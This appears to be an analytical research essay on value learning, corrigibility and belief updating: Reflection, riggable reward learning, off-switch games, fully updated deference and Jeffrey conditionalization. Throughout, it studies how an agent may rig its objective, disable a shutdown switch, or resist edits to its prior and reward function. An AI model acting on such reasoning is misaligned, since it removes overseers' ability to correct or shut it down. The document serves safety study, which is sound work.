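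#### The betting argument

Van Fraassen argued for accepting even these results, because people who violate Reflection will agree to a series of bets that loses them money whatever happens. Maher works through the argument for the driver, who thinks there is an even chance of having ten drinks tonight. In the afternoon, a bookmaker offers a bet in which the driver loses 1 unit if they stay sober, wins 2 if they drink and can't drive safely, and loses 2 if they drink and can. The sober driver is sure that they would be unsafe after drinking, so the bet looks worth half a unit on average. If the driver does get drunk, the bookmaker offers a second bet, which pays 1 if they can drive safely and costs 3 if they can't. The drunk driver gladly accepts. In every case, the driver loses a total of 1 unit.

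Maher replies that the driver knows in the afternoon that they would accept the second bet when drunk, so they should value the first bet at −1 and turn it down. Briggs finds this unconvincing and argues instead that the problem the bets expose is self-doubt, meaning that the driver expects to reason badly. Expecting to reason badly is different from holding contradictory beliefs, and it may be entirely justified.

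Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, denies that the loss is certain. The bookmaker has to offer the second bet only when the driver's later probability has a particular value, which requires knowing that probability without error. If the bookmaker gets it wrong, the driver may come out ahead. Rescorla then considers cases in which people can become certain of something false, including something about their own beliefs. In these cases, no set of bets guarantees a loss for someone who updates by Bayes' rule, even if they violate Reflection, but some set of bets does for anyone who follows a different updating rule. The betting argument may therefore support Bayes' rule without supporting Reflection.

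Van Fraassen (1995) defended the principle again, this time without relying on bets, by arguing that anyone who updates by Bayes' rule must satisfy it. But Jonathan Weisberg pointed out that this argument assumes people are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and will know their own new beliefs. The driver is certain that they won't update that way, so Reflection looks indefensible as a universal requirement.

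#### What makes a foreseen change learning

The counterexamples are still useful because they show what people object to in a foreseen change. In another of Maher's cases, a bookmaker offers a bet on a coin toss that pays $1 for a correct call and costs $2 for a wrong one. If you think heads and tails are equally likely, it is best not to bet. A free and harmless drug would make you certain of one result, but you can't tell in advance which. If you trusted your drugged self, you would take the drug, bet, and expect to win $1. In fact, you would be choosing heads or tails at random and would lose 50 cents on average.

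You regard a change in belief as learning when you expect the resulting belief to be true as often as its confidence implies, whatever caused the change. Maher varies the examples to show that it doesn't matter whether the cause is a drug or something more respectable, such as testimony. If Persi, a magician, can make the coin land as he likes and will truthfully tell you what he plans, asking him is learning. If he has no idea how the coin will land but is so persuasive that you would believe him anyway, asking him is no better than taking the drug. Taking the drug can also be a way of learning, if a genie makes the coin land however the drug leads you to expect.

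Maher proposes that to regard a future change in belief as learning is just to satisfy Reflection for that change. On this view, a change can count as learning even if it brings no new evidence from outside. For example, someone who doesn't know the square root of 289 can expect to be right after working on it for a while, so they can regard the result as something they will learn. Writing a number directly into an agent's memory can count too, as the genie example shows. The die-rolling engineer's number doesn't count because it has no link to the correct objective.

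If learning means satisfying Reflection, as Maher proposes, then "satisfy Reflection whenever you are learning" is no longer advice, because nobody can break it. The proposal describes what an agent regards as learning but doesn't settle whether the agent is right to regard it that way. Maher doubts that there is a more objective notion of learning.

Briggs gives the principle some content again by saying when a later belief deserves trust. Under some idealising assumptions, Reflection follows if the agent is certain of two things: that it will update by Bayes' rule, and that the evidence it updates on will be true. Few agents can be certain of either, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

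P(X | my later probability for X will be r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed what its later evidence would justify, averaged over the evidence it might have. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi knows how the coin will land, and you know that he will convince you completely either way. If he reports heads, the report justifies a probability of 0.95, which is the 0.9 chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 0.1 for a lucky guess. You will go to 1, so D is 0.05. If you learn today that you will end up certain of heads, you should move to 0.95. The change in your belief from talking to Persi is therefore mostly learning, with a small amount of alteration.

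For LSQ, D usually cancels the whole effect of the drug. Briggs also considers a version in which God could justify the belief by descending from the clouds and announcing that you can fly. If this happens, you will be 99% confident with good reason. Otherwise your evidence supports only 0.1% confidence. Suppose the announcement and the drug each have a one in a thousand chance, independently. If you then learn that you will be 99% confident, the two explanations are about equally likely, so you should now be about 50% confident that you can fly.

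For the number set by a die roll, D is the whole difference between 0.69 and 0.2. Briggs's formula follows from the rules of probability alone and does not by itself detect tampering. The agent must already know how its later belief will come about and how far its evidence would justify that belief.

This knowledge is hardest to get when the standard for judging evidence changes as well. In one of Briggs's examples, you are agnostic but 90% confident that you would come to believe in God if you enrolled at William James University, where the professors think that people may choose what to believe. Your later belief is no evidence about God if the university would ruin your judgement, but it deserves trust if the university would teach you to notice a kind of evidence that you now miss. If the university would do some of both, the belief deserves partial trust, as with Persi. This is the counterexample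 closest to a change in an interpretation rule. The probabilities don't determine which description of the university is correct, so you have to judge that by the standards you have before you enroll.

An agent's advance trust can also be misplaced. It may trust a worthless source completely, or one that it controls.

### An objective fixed by the world

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while already acting to maximise it, so it may have a reason to influence what it learns. In a well-designed learning process, the correct objective depends on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't change. The agent's observations only reveal which environment it is in.

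Three ingredients make this exact. The environment, μ, settles what the agent would observe in response to anything it might do. The agent has a prior over possible environments. Finally, a rule called η gives the probability of each reward function R in each environment. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process **uninfluenceable** if there is some η for which the agent's beliefs after any complete history h are:

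P(R | h) = Σμ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent works out which environments fit what it has seen, looks up what η says about each one, and takes the average.

A process is **unriggable** if nothing the agent does can shift the average reward function it expects to end up with. This is close to the condition Armstrong set for the agent choosing between cakes and deaths. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

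#### Asking a parent

In the paper's main example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer permanently settles the choice. It is easier to do well in banking, which earns 10 by the banker's reward function, while medicine earns 1 by the doctor's. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

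| What the child believes beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

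If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either of them reveals it. The rule η assigns "banker" to the world where both would say "banker" and "doctor" to the world where both would say "doctor".

If the child is certain that the parents disagree, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. Armstrong and colleagues say that this isn't really learning. They also show how much reward the child might give up to get the easier objective. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child will still ask her, because becoming a banker earns 9 after that reduction, while asking the father leads to a career worth 1.

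When the answers are independent, the child can't make "banker" any more likely by choosing one parent over the other. Even so, no η produces the child's beliefs. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banker is the right career, and a child who asks the father becomes certain that it is doctor. This world is still possible after either answer, so η would have to assign both careers to it. It can't, because in this world there is no fact about the right career until the child asks somebody.

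In all three cases, the child asks the same question, may hear the same answer, and responds the same way, so someone who watched only the conversation couldn't tell which kind of process it was.

#### What goes wrong when the agent has influence

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small grid world and trained agents in it. Money lies one square north of the starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose objective was whatever the mother would say, which they treated as the correct answer.

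With independent answers, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It earned 5.2 on average by its own accounting, but 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, against 5.0 for the comparison agent. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them both. Its belief stayed at 50–50 if it didn't ask, so heading straight for the money counted as 4.9. This earned −0.1 by the correct objective. When the parents were certain to disagree, the ordinary agent walked to the mother and back to hear an answer that was already certain, and earned 9.5, while the comparison agent earned 9.9.

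These results come from a world with twelve squares and a learning rule chosen to bring out the problem. They show that the problem can occur, but not how often a practical system would have it. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that every riggable process, possibly after its reward functions are reassigned, can lead the agent to choose a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative by every objective it might learn.

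An unriggable learning process rules out this kind of loss, but it still lets an agent reverse its objective. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent's objective is for that colour to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the objectives, so that it wants its opponent to win. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one it wants to win. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

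In a result that resembles superconditioning, Armstrong and colleagues show how to construct, for every unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history and therefore the same best behaviour. The construction may require a larger set of possible environments. In the case of the independent parents, it assigns one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two rewards when they disagree. This gives the correct averages, but nobody meant the child to have such an objective. A suitable η can nearly always be invented afterwards, but an agent can learn what its designers intended only if they had reason to choose that η.

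#### The rule that observations leave alone

An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable learning process. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour's time, the agent can write its own reward. Armstrong and colleagues propose referring instead to what somebody would have written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent may still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing about its objective from the result.

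People who want to be able to correct an agent later may find this remedy unwelcome. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

They have to settle it in η, because observations don't change η. In the formula for uninfluenceable learning, observations change P(μ | h), the agent's beliefs about the environment, but not P(R | η, μ). Even an agent that knew every fact about its environment would still need η to determine what those facts imply about its objective.

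Later observations can therefore correct an edit to the child's beliefs about the parents, but not an edit to the child's rule. Suppose the child's rule is that the mother's answer is correct, and the parents' answers are independent. If an engineer makes the child too confident that she will say "banker", asking her corrects this immediately, as long as the child still gives "doctor" some probability. If the engineer instead changes the rule so that the father's answer is correct, the child stays at 50–50 after hearing the mother's answer. If the parents always agree, changing the rule has no effect on what the child concludes, so nobody would notice the change.

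A designer might try to make the agent unsure about η as well. The agent could have several possible rules, with a probability for each that may depend on the environment. But averaging them gives, for each environment, a single set of probabilities over reward functions:

P(R | μ) = Σᵢ P(ηᵢ | μ) × P(R | ηᵢ, μ)

This average is a rule of the same type as η. The agent can now learn which of the original rules to follow, and it could take into account who wrote each one, but only in the way the averaged rule specifies.

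An agent may well observe an engineer rewriting its rule η, since the rewrite is an event in the world. The agent uses the old rule to determine what this event implies about the objective until the rewrite takes effect, and the new rule after that.

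## How an agent regards a planned edit to its prior

An agent that finds out an engineer is about to rewrite its prior can judge the plan only by its current prior. Suppose the agent with objectives A and B must soon commit to one of them. It scores 1 if it serves the correct objective and 0 if it serves the other. The agent gives A a probability of 0.8, so if nothing else happens, it will serve A, with an expected score of 0.80.

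The agent would benefit from hearing from the overseer before it chooses an objective. The overseer is right 90% of the time, which is reliable enough that the agent would serve whichever objective the overseer named, so it expects 0.90. It expects much less if an engineer plans to set B's probability to 0.69 regardless of the truth. The edited agent would serve B, and the unedited agent thinks B has only a 0.20 probability of being correct, so it values the plan at 0.20.

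But perhaps the engineer will make the edit only if the overseer would have reported "B". The agent would then serve B in exactly the cases where a report would have led it to, so the plan is worth 0.90, the same as the report. More generally, let t be the chance that the engineer makes the edit if B is correct, and f the chance if A is correct:

value of the plan = 0.8 × (1 − f) + 0.2 × t

The plan is worth more than 0.80 when t is more than four times f. The engineer who copies the overseer has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a ratio of nine. The engineer who rolls a die has 0.26 for both, so the plan is worth 0.64. The threshold of four matches the agent's 4:1 odds in favour of A, so the agent welcomes an edit under the same condition that would lead it to change its mind in response to evidence. It objects to an edit when it believes the engineer's decision depends too little on which objective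 is correct.

### Why free information never looks harmful

The overseer's report could not have lowered the agent's expected payoff. I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, which Neth (2025) sets out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Let e be a possible result of looking, and let U(a | e) be the expected payoff of action a given that result. Then:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ U(a | e) ≥ maxₐ U(a)

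The inequality holds because the action that seems best now will still be available after the agent sees the result. Taking that action regardless of the result would give exactly the right-hand side, and choosing the best action for each result can't do worse.

This reasoning can fail for an edit because the edited agent may not choose the action that the present agent would choose if it learned the same thing. Suppose the overseer is right only 60% of the time. A report of "B" would raise B's probability to just 0.27, so the agent would serve A whatever the overseer reported, and its expected payoff would stay at 0.80. If an engineer instead sets B's probability to 0.69 whenever this overseer would say "B", the edited agent serves B in those cases, and the expected payoff falls to 0.60.

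Neth finds the same gap in the off-switch game. An assistant is deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. It thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to the owner, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average. Proposing the hotel and obeying the answer is worth 40.5 if the owner always answers correctly, but less than 40 if more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading. If 2% were misleading, the assistant would still be willing to hear the answer, as Good's theorem requires, but it would book the hotel whatever the owner said.

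Neth concludes that the designers' choice of prior still matters, although the off-switch game was supposed to make designers less dependent on getting such details right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that an agent with a wrong prior about people's rationality or values can resist correction even within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Good's theorem assumes that the information doesn't change the agent's options or utility function, and that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet all of these conditions. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. An agent that assigns any nonzero probability to updating wrongly will also, in some situations, do better by refusing the information. It has good reason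 to allow for that chance, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

A planned edit to the rule for interpreting reports gives the agent a very strong reason not to wait for the overseer's report. If the agent knows that an engineer will reverse the rule just before the overseer speaks, it expects 0.80 from acting at once and 0.10 from waiting.

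### When more evidence will follow

The payoff an agent expects to lose from an edit also depends on how much the agent will learn before it has to act. The table gives the payoff the unedited agent expects from each plan, assuming each of the overseer's reports has an independent 90% chance of being right. The engineer carries out the plan regardless of which objective is correct.

| Planned edit | Act at once | Act after 1 report | Act after 3 reports |
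|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Raise the odds of B ninefold | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Delete A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reverse the rule for reports | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The agent expects to lose 0.60 from the ninefold edit if it has to act at once, but nothing if it will hear even one report first. A report of "A" moves the odds from 9:4 back to 1:4, so the agent still follows the report. It therefore objects to a change in weights mainly because of what it will do before the evidence comes in. Waiting doesn't reduce the loss from the deletion, and it increases the loss from the reversed rule.

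These estimates are the agent's own, and they can be badly wrong. Suppose the overseer has been naming the wrong objective 90% of the time. Reversing the rule would then fix the error, and after three reports the edited agent would serve the correct objective 97% of the time. The unedited agent would still value the edit at 0.03, because it makes that estimate with the faulty rule.

An agent can welcome a repair like this if it already has some doubt about its rule. If it gives a 10% chance to the overseer being this unreliable, one report is worth only 0.82 to it. An engineer who knows which kind of overseer the agent has, and reverses the rule only when that is correct, raises the value to 0.90. But the agent can see this only because its prior already includes the possibility that the rule is wrong in this way, and because it expects the engineer to know whether it is.

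### Agents that judge an edit by its result

In all of these calculations, the value of an edit depends on which objective is correct. An agent that instead values an edit by what it will believe afterwards may want the edit for bad reasons. Suppose that serving B would yield 3 if B were correct, while serving A would still yield 1 if A were correct. By the agent's present beliefs, an unconditional edit to 0.69 is worth 0.60, less than the 0.80 it can expect from serving A. If the agent values the edit using its later probability, the edit looks worth about 2.08, so the agent has a reason to ask for it whichever objective is correct.

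The child who asks the mother in order to become a banker has the same motive. The blog post *Learning values versus indifference* describes this motive in an agent that takes people's answers as the definition of its objective. A reply to the post attributes the motive to treating people's words as the truth rather than as evidence of it.

The post also discusses giving the agent a compensating reward whenever its objective changes, so that its expected payoff stays the same. This agent would not object to an edit, but it would also have no reason to protect its learning process.

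### Fully updated deference

Supporters of value learning hope that an agent's uncertainty will make it defer, letting people's decisions override its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty will not make an agent defer if it expects to go on learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives an example with three candidate objectives, each with a probability of one third. The agent begins to pursue one of them, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that it chose the wrong one. It then gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

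Suppose a compromise would achieve 50% of what is possible under either objective. If the agent shuts down, people will pursue the correct objective themselves and achieve 60%. Shutting down then beats the compromise, even though people are less capable than the agent. But the agent can also avoid shutdown, find out which objective is correct, and pursue that one. If this would achieve 95%, it is the best option, and the agent has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

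Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the off-switch paper. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision about the switch. If the robot has other sources of information, it may do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to edits to the prior as well as to shutdown. An agent's value-learning prior, combined with all the evidence it could gather, implies some final target, and the agent can foresee reaching it. A different prior may imply a different target. A change of prior therefore looks to the agent like a change of goal, and it has reason to resist the change, as an agent with a fixed objective would.

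#### Whether a prior implies a final target

As the agent gathers evidence, its probability may concentrate on one objective. If no evidence can separate the remaining candidates, it maximises their average, weighted by probability. Either way, an agent that maximises expected utility ends up behaving as if it had a fixed objective. This causes trouble only if that objective is wrong. According to Arbital's article, the objective is likely to be far from what people want under any prior that anyone now knows how to write down.

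Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain which colour that is and sincerely wants to know. When people say they like red, it makes the paperclips red. Its uncertainty is about a question that hardly matters to them, and learning the answer gives it no reason to stop making paperclips.

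Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replies in the same article that an agent could become certain of such a bad objective only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. Even if the prior excludes the true objective, it may include one so close that maximising it gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had. That would probably be far more than they could achieve on their own.

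This is a good answer if "close" means close in results. An objective can also be close in that it agrees with people's wishes in every familiar case, but that doesn't guarantee close results elsewhere. For example, the reward function in *Inverse Reward Design* was right about dirt and grass and left out only lava.

Russell's reply can be extended if the true objective is among those the agent considers possible and the evidence can identify it. The agent would then eventually learn the correct objective, so an edit that led it to a different one would be a mistake. It would resist a harmless or useful edit only because of a false belief, and a more capable agent should have fewer false beliefs. On this view, the problem comes from bad priors and poor calibration, and the agent's plan to keep learning does not add to it.

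That reply deals with wrong weights, which evidence corrects, but not with a wrong interpretation rule, because the rule determines what the agent counts as a mistake.

The reply also assumes a prior that is sure to reach the right target, and anyone who could write one would have little need to edit it later. People want a correctable agent in case they get the prior wrong. Yudkowsky agrees with Russell that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, so looking for such a rule is progress. But he says of an AI built on a successful rule: "That system, once booted, still wouldn't let you edit the meta utility function." The meta utility function here is the value-learning prior.

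#### Whether the agent can foresee the target

An agent can have a reason to block an edit to its prior even if it doesn't know which objective it will end up with, as long as it expects to be able to find out. Suppose an engineer plans to listen to one report from the overseer and delete whichever objective the report goes against. The agent values this plan at 0.90, but it expects 0.97 if it can block the deletion and hear three reports instead. It therefore has a reason to stop the engineer from acting on what the overseer says, even though it would like to keep the overseer as a source of evidence.

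This reason is weaker if the extra evidence is hard to get or will take a long time to arrive. An agent that must act today may find that 0.90 is the best available option. Real agents may also stay far from fully informed for a long time, during which people can improve the model of human behaviour that the agents use. This is one of the few replies that covers wrong interpretation rules as well as wrong weights, but it works by giving people time to fix them. Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. An agent that can predict this has a reason to protect itself in advance.

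Russell points out that "keep observing" is an action, which the agent could announce before taking. If people might object, perhaps because the agent is using scarce resources, announcing the plan is at least as good as going ahead without asking. This holds in the original off-switch game, where the human knows the value of the action and chooses rationally, but fails in some games where the agent has private information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find that an agent playing optimally with a perfectly rational human may still avoid shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less, although it never lowers their expected shared payoff.

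Designers might instead try to convince the agent that no observation could reveal which objective is correct, so that it has nothing to gain by waiting. But the agent defers to people because it thinks their behaviour reflects the correct objective, which implies that it can learn the objective by watching them. If it were convinced that it couldn't, it would no longer have a reason to defer.

#### Whether a changed prior is a changed goal

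An agent that judges the future by its current utility function will usually want to keep that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that could rewrite its utility function to give every outcome the maximum score. Its future self would then have no reason to play well, and the present agent wants to win, so it leaves the function alone. The paper proves that such an agent's best policies are essentially non-modifying along the course it actually follows. If the designers got the function wrong and try to replace it, the agent will resist, as Soares's faulty agent resists further learning.

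Arbital's article extends this argument by default to an agent with a prior over objectives, but it doesn't hold for every kind of edit. If evidence can separate the candidate objectives, changing their weights doesn't change the final target. The agent expects 0.97 after three reports with or without the ninefold edit, so the only risk it faces is acting too early. If behaviour can't separate the objectives, the edited weights last and the argument applies in full. It also applies to deleting the correct objective and to rewriting the interpretation rule. An agent of this kind would most resist the edits that evidence can't undo, including the repairs it most needs, and would least resist those that evidence will undo anyway.

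In one respect, the agent should find an edit easier to accept than shutdown, because an edit leaves its abilities intact. If people shut the agent down and work alone, they may achieve less than it would have. With an edit, its only remaining objection is to the target the edited agent would pursue. The difference may be small in practice, since people who shut an AI down will probably repair and restart it.

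A value learner might also accept an edit because people want to be able to make one. Most people want to keep control of powerful machines, and an agent that learned what people want would learn this too. It could then let an engineer change its weights even if it thought the change was a mistake. But the agent has to learn this wish through its interpretation rule. If a faulty rule makes it interpret protests as approval, it may well misread a request for repair.

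#### When people's alarm comes as a surprise

A more ambitious reply is that a good Bayesian never finishes updating. Suppose an agent is nearly certain of its objective when people suddenly try to stop it, clearly frightened and apparently not confused. If this would be a one-in-a-billion event under every objective the agent considers possible, it should suspect that it has left something out. Physicists had a great deal of evidence for Newton's mechanics, but little of it counted against relativity, because it came from situations in which the two theories predict almost the same thing. Similarly, an agent that has learned a lot about people's wishes in ordinary conditions could still discover that new conditions call for a different objective.

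Bayes' rule doesn't produce this suspicion by itself. If the alarm is equally unlikely under A and B, it doesn't change their relative odds. The agent also needs a way to come up with new objectives, or at least some probability reserved for objectives not on its list.

Suppose the agent reserves a probability of one in a million that its list of objectives is missing something, and thinks that if something is missing, people will react with alarm 10% of the time. When it sees the alarm, the odds that something is missing rise to 100 to 1. Because it reserved this probability, the agent can recognise a missing objective as well as wrong weights, and it has a reason to let an engineer add to the list.

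The reply helps much less with a faulty interpretation rule, because the agent uses that rule to judge how surprising the evidence is. If the agent thinks people panic about good plans one time in a hundred, the same alarm leaves only about a 1 in 100,000 chance that something is missing. A reversed rule can be even harder to detect. In the earlier protest example, no sequence of protests and approvals is more than four times as likely under the correct rule as under the reversed one. However long people protested, an agent that seriously considered both rules would never get more than fourfold evidence against the wrong one, which is far weaker than the evidence from the one-in-a-billion alarm.

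The agent must also keep treating surprises as something to explain. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent able to modify itself may start treating events that contradict its predictions as noise. It could then keep complying in familiar tests after correction had stopped changing its beliefs. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay on whether engineers can make AI correctable by trial and error, argues that designers must make sure an agent's understanding that it may be flawed doesn't fade as it learns more and tries to fix its own thinking. It is easy to write a toy prior in which certain doubts never go away, but much harder to build such doubts into a realistic general reasoner that has to become confident about almost everything else.

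The reserve for unlisted objectives is also part of the value-learning prior. If an engineer sets it to zero, the agent will have to treat the same alarm as a one-in-a-billion coincidence.

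## Whether an edited agent can later discount the edit

Suppose an edit raises the probability an agent gives B from 0.2 to 0.69, and the agent then learns that the editor was an impostor who had no idea which objective was correct. The agent should return to 0.2, but it may stay at 0.69 even if it follows the rules of probability perfectly. An agent that had reached 0.69 by listening to the same impostor would return to 0.2.

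Learning that a source was worthless is different from learning that it was wrong. In an example from *Problems for Credulism*, Ernie says that a pet called Precious is a bird, which is a reason to think that Precious can fly. If Orna says that Precious is a dog, her evidence opposes Ernie's. If Ursula says that Ernie was only guessing, her evidence undermines his by removing the reason to think that Precious can fly, but it gives no reason to think that Precious can't. News of the impostor is like Ursula's remark, because it doesn't count in favour of A.

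### Two agents at 0.69

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the person at its control terminal is an impostor, who picks an objective by tossing a coin. Otherwise the person is the real overseer, who is right 17 times out of 18. The person at the terminal is therefore right 90% of the time, as in the original example. The agent sees no connection between the person's identity and which objective is correct.

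In the table, the informed agent hears the person report "B" and updates by Bayes' rule. For the edited agent, the person instead opens the agent's settings, changes the probability of B from 0.2 to 9/13, and changes nothing else.

| | Before | Informed agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B correct, real overseer | 0.180 | 0.654 | 0.623 |
| B correct, impostor | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.069 |
| A correct, real overseer | 0.720 | 0.154 | 0.277 |
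| A correct, impostor | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.031 |
| Probability of B | 0.200 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Probability of B after learning of the impostor | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.692 |

When the agents learn that the person was an impostor, they rule out both rows with the real overseer and rescale the other two. Before rescaling, the informed agent has 0.038 for B and 0.154 for A, which is the original 1:4 ratio. The edited agent has 0.069 for B and 0.031 for A, which is still 9:4.

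The agents also differ in how suspicious they are before they learn who the source was. The report raises the informed agent's probability of an impostor from 0.10 to 0.19, because the real overseer would be unlikely to say "B". The edited agent's suspicion stays at 0.10. If the source turns out to be the real overseer, the informed agent's probability of B rises to 0.81, while the edited agent's stays at 0.69.

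### Why the impostor makes no difference

Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for learning without becoming certain of anything. Konek's *The Art of Learning* illustrates it with a pathologist who looks at stained cells and becomes 80% confident that they show a particular carcinoma, but can't say which features of the cells led to that judgment. The pathologist then has to estimate the patient's chance of survival.

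Jeffrey's rule, known as **Jeffrey conditionalization**, starts from a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true, called a partition. Experience changes the probabilities of the alternatives directly, and the rule works out the rest. If the alternatives are A and B, the new probability of any other claim X is:

P′(X) = P(X | A) × P′(A) + P(X | B) × P′(B)

P stands for the probabilities before the shift and P′ for those after it. The formula follows from the laws of probability if the shift leaves the probability of everything else, given each alternative, where it was:

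P′(X | A) = P(X | A) and P′(X | B) = P(X | B)

This property is called **rigidity**. In the example, the pathologist learns something about which disease the patient has by looking at the cells, but nothing more about how patients with that disease fare.

Weisberg argued in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009) that rigidity prevents a later discovery from undermining what somebody learned from experience. Konek gives the example of a person whose left arm starts to tingle and who fears a heart attack. News that this person had spent an hour leaning on one elbow would have had no bearing on the risk before the tingling, but afterwards it is a great relief, because a pinched nerve would explain the tingling. So the experience has to both raise the probability of a heart attack and make the elbow relevant to it. A rigid shift in the probability of a heart attack can't do the second.

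The proof takes three lines. Let S be the claim that the source is an impostor, and let s be its probability.

1. S is independent of the objective before the shift, so P(S | A) = P(S | B) = s.
2. The shift is rigid, so P′(S | A) = P′(S | B) = s.
3. By Bayes' rule, P′(B | S) = s × P′(B) / [s × P′(B) + s × P′(A)] = P′(B).

Learning S therefore doesn't change the probability that the shift gave B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* proves the same result for a jelly bean that looks red under possibly tricky lighting.

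Weisberg and the philosophers who replied are writing about perception, and they don't argue that the proof applies to an edited prior. That inference seems safe for an edit that changes only the weights on the objectives. An engineer who changes the stored weights and leaves all the conditional probabilities alone has made a rigid shift by construction, whereas it is open to doubt whether perception is ever rigid, and Konek thinks it plausibly never is. The inference is less secure for a system that doesn't store a separate number for B, since an edit to B may change other things too.

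If the edit changed only the weights, the agent's odds would still be nine times what they would have been without it, even after the agent saw a signed confession from the impostor.

### Whether the shift was applied to the right alternatives

The most common reply to Weisberg is that Jeffrey's rule is fine but he applies it to the wrong partition. *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* (Wagner, 2011) points out that rigidity clearly fails for the partition in Weisberg's argument, so the rule should not be applied to it. With a suitable partition, later discoveries can undermine earlier ones just as Weisberg wants. *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining* (Lange, 2024) also argues that the answer is to choose the partition that captures the direct impact of the evidence.

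A suitable partition has to be quite detailed. If somebody glimpses a tablecloth in dim light and thinks it looks green, tricky lighting, which used to be irrelevant to the colour, becomes a reason to doubt that it is green. According to the blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, the alternatives must therefore cover the lighting, the state of the person's eyes and whether the person is dreaming, as well as whether the cloth is green.

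Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, illustrates this with a parent who comes home to a bicycle that looks green. Earlier, a colleague claimed, perhaps jokingly, to have spiked the coffee with a drug that distorts colours. Miller distinguishes the changes that experience makes directly from those that then follow from the updating rule. The rule can't create a connection between the bicycle's colour and the drug, but the experience can if it directly sets the probabilities of combinations such as "green and drugged" and "green and sober".

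An engineer can do the same by writing all four probabilities from the informed agent's column into the edited agent, instead of changing one number. This is still a prior edit, because the agent hasn't observed or weighed anything. Yet when the agent learns that the person at the terminal was an impostor, its probability of B goes back to 0.2. Writing a belief directly into an agent therefore doesn't by itself protect the belief from later doubt. The ninefold edit protected the belief because it changed the probability of B without connecting B to the person who made the change.

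*Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* defends this reply but admits a drawback: most of what is interesting about undermining now happens before Jeffrey's rule is applied, and the rule doesn't explain it. This leaves a gap in a theory of perception. It also means that whoever edits an agent's prior has to write in the connection that would let the agent later discount the edit, and an impostor has no reason to do that.

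The connection also covers only the doubts the engineer thought of. Suppose the real overseer made the four-number edit but meant it for a different robot. If the agent treated that kind of mix-up as independent of the four combinations, it stays at 0.69 after learning of the mistake.

The informed agent has a similar problem. It can treat the message "B" as fallible evidence, but it is certain that it received the message. If it later learns that its record of messages is corrupt, Bayes' rule gives it no way to become less certain, because a claim with probability 1 is independent of everything else. Gallow makes this point in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* about people who retreat from "the cube is red" to "the cube looks red". They may later learn that a drug has made them bad judges of how things look.

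### An agent with no idea where its belief came from

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, goes further and argues that in Weisberg's case the belief should survive. Sophia looks at a sock, and her probability that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. She then becomes certain that the lighting makes every sock look red. If the experience changed only her probability for the sock's colour, as Weisberg's setup requires, she has no opinion about whether the change came from her eyes, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of reason. Learning about the lighting therefore gives her no reason to change her mind. It seems obvious to readers that she should go back to 0.1 because they know, as Sophia does not, that the change came from her eyes.

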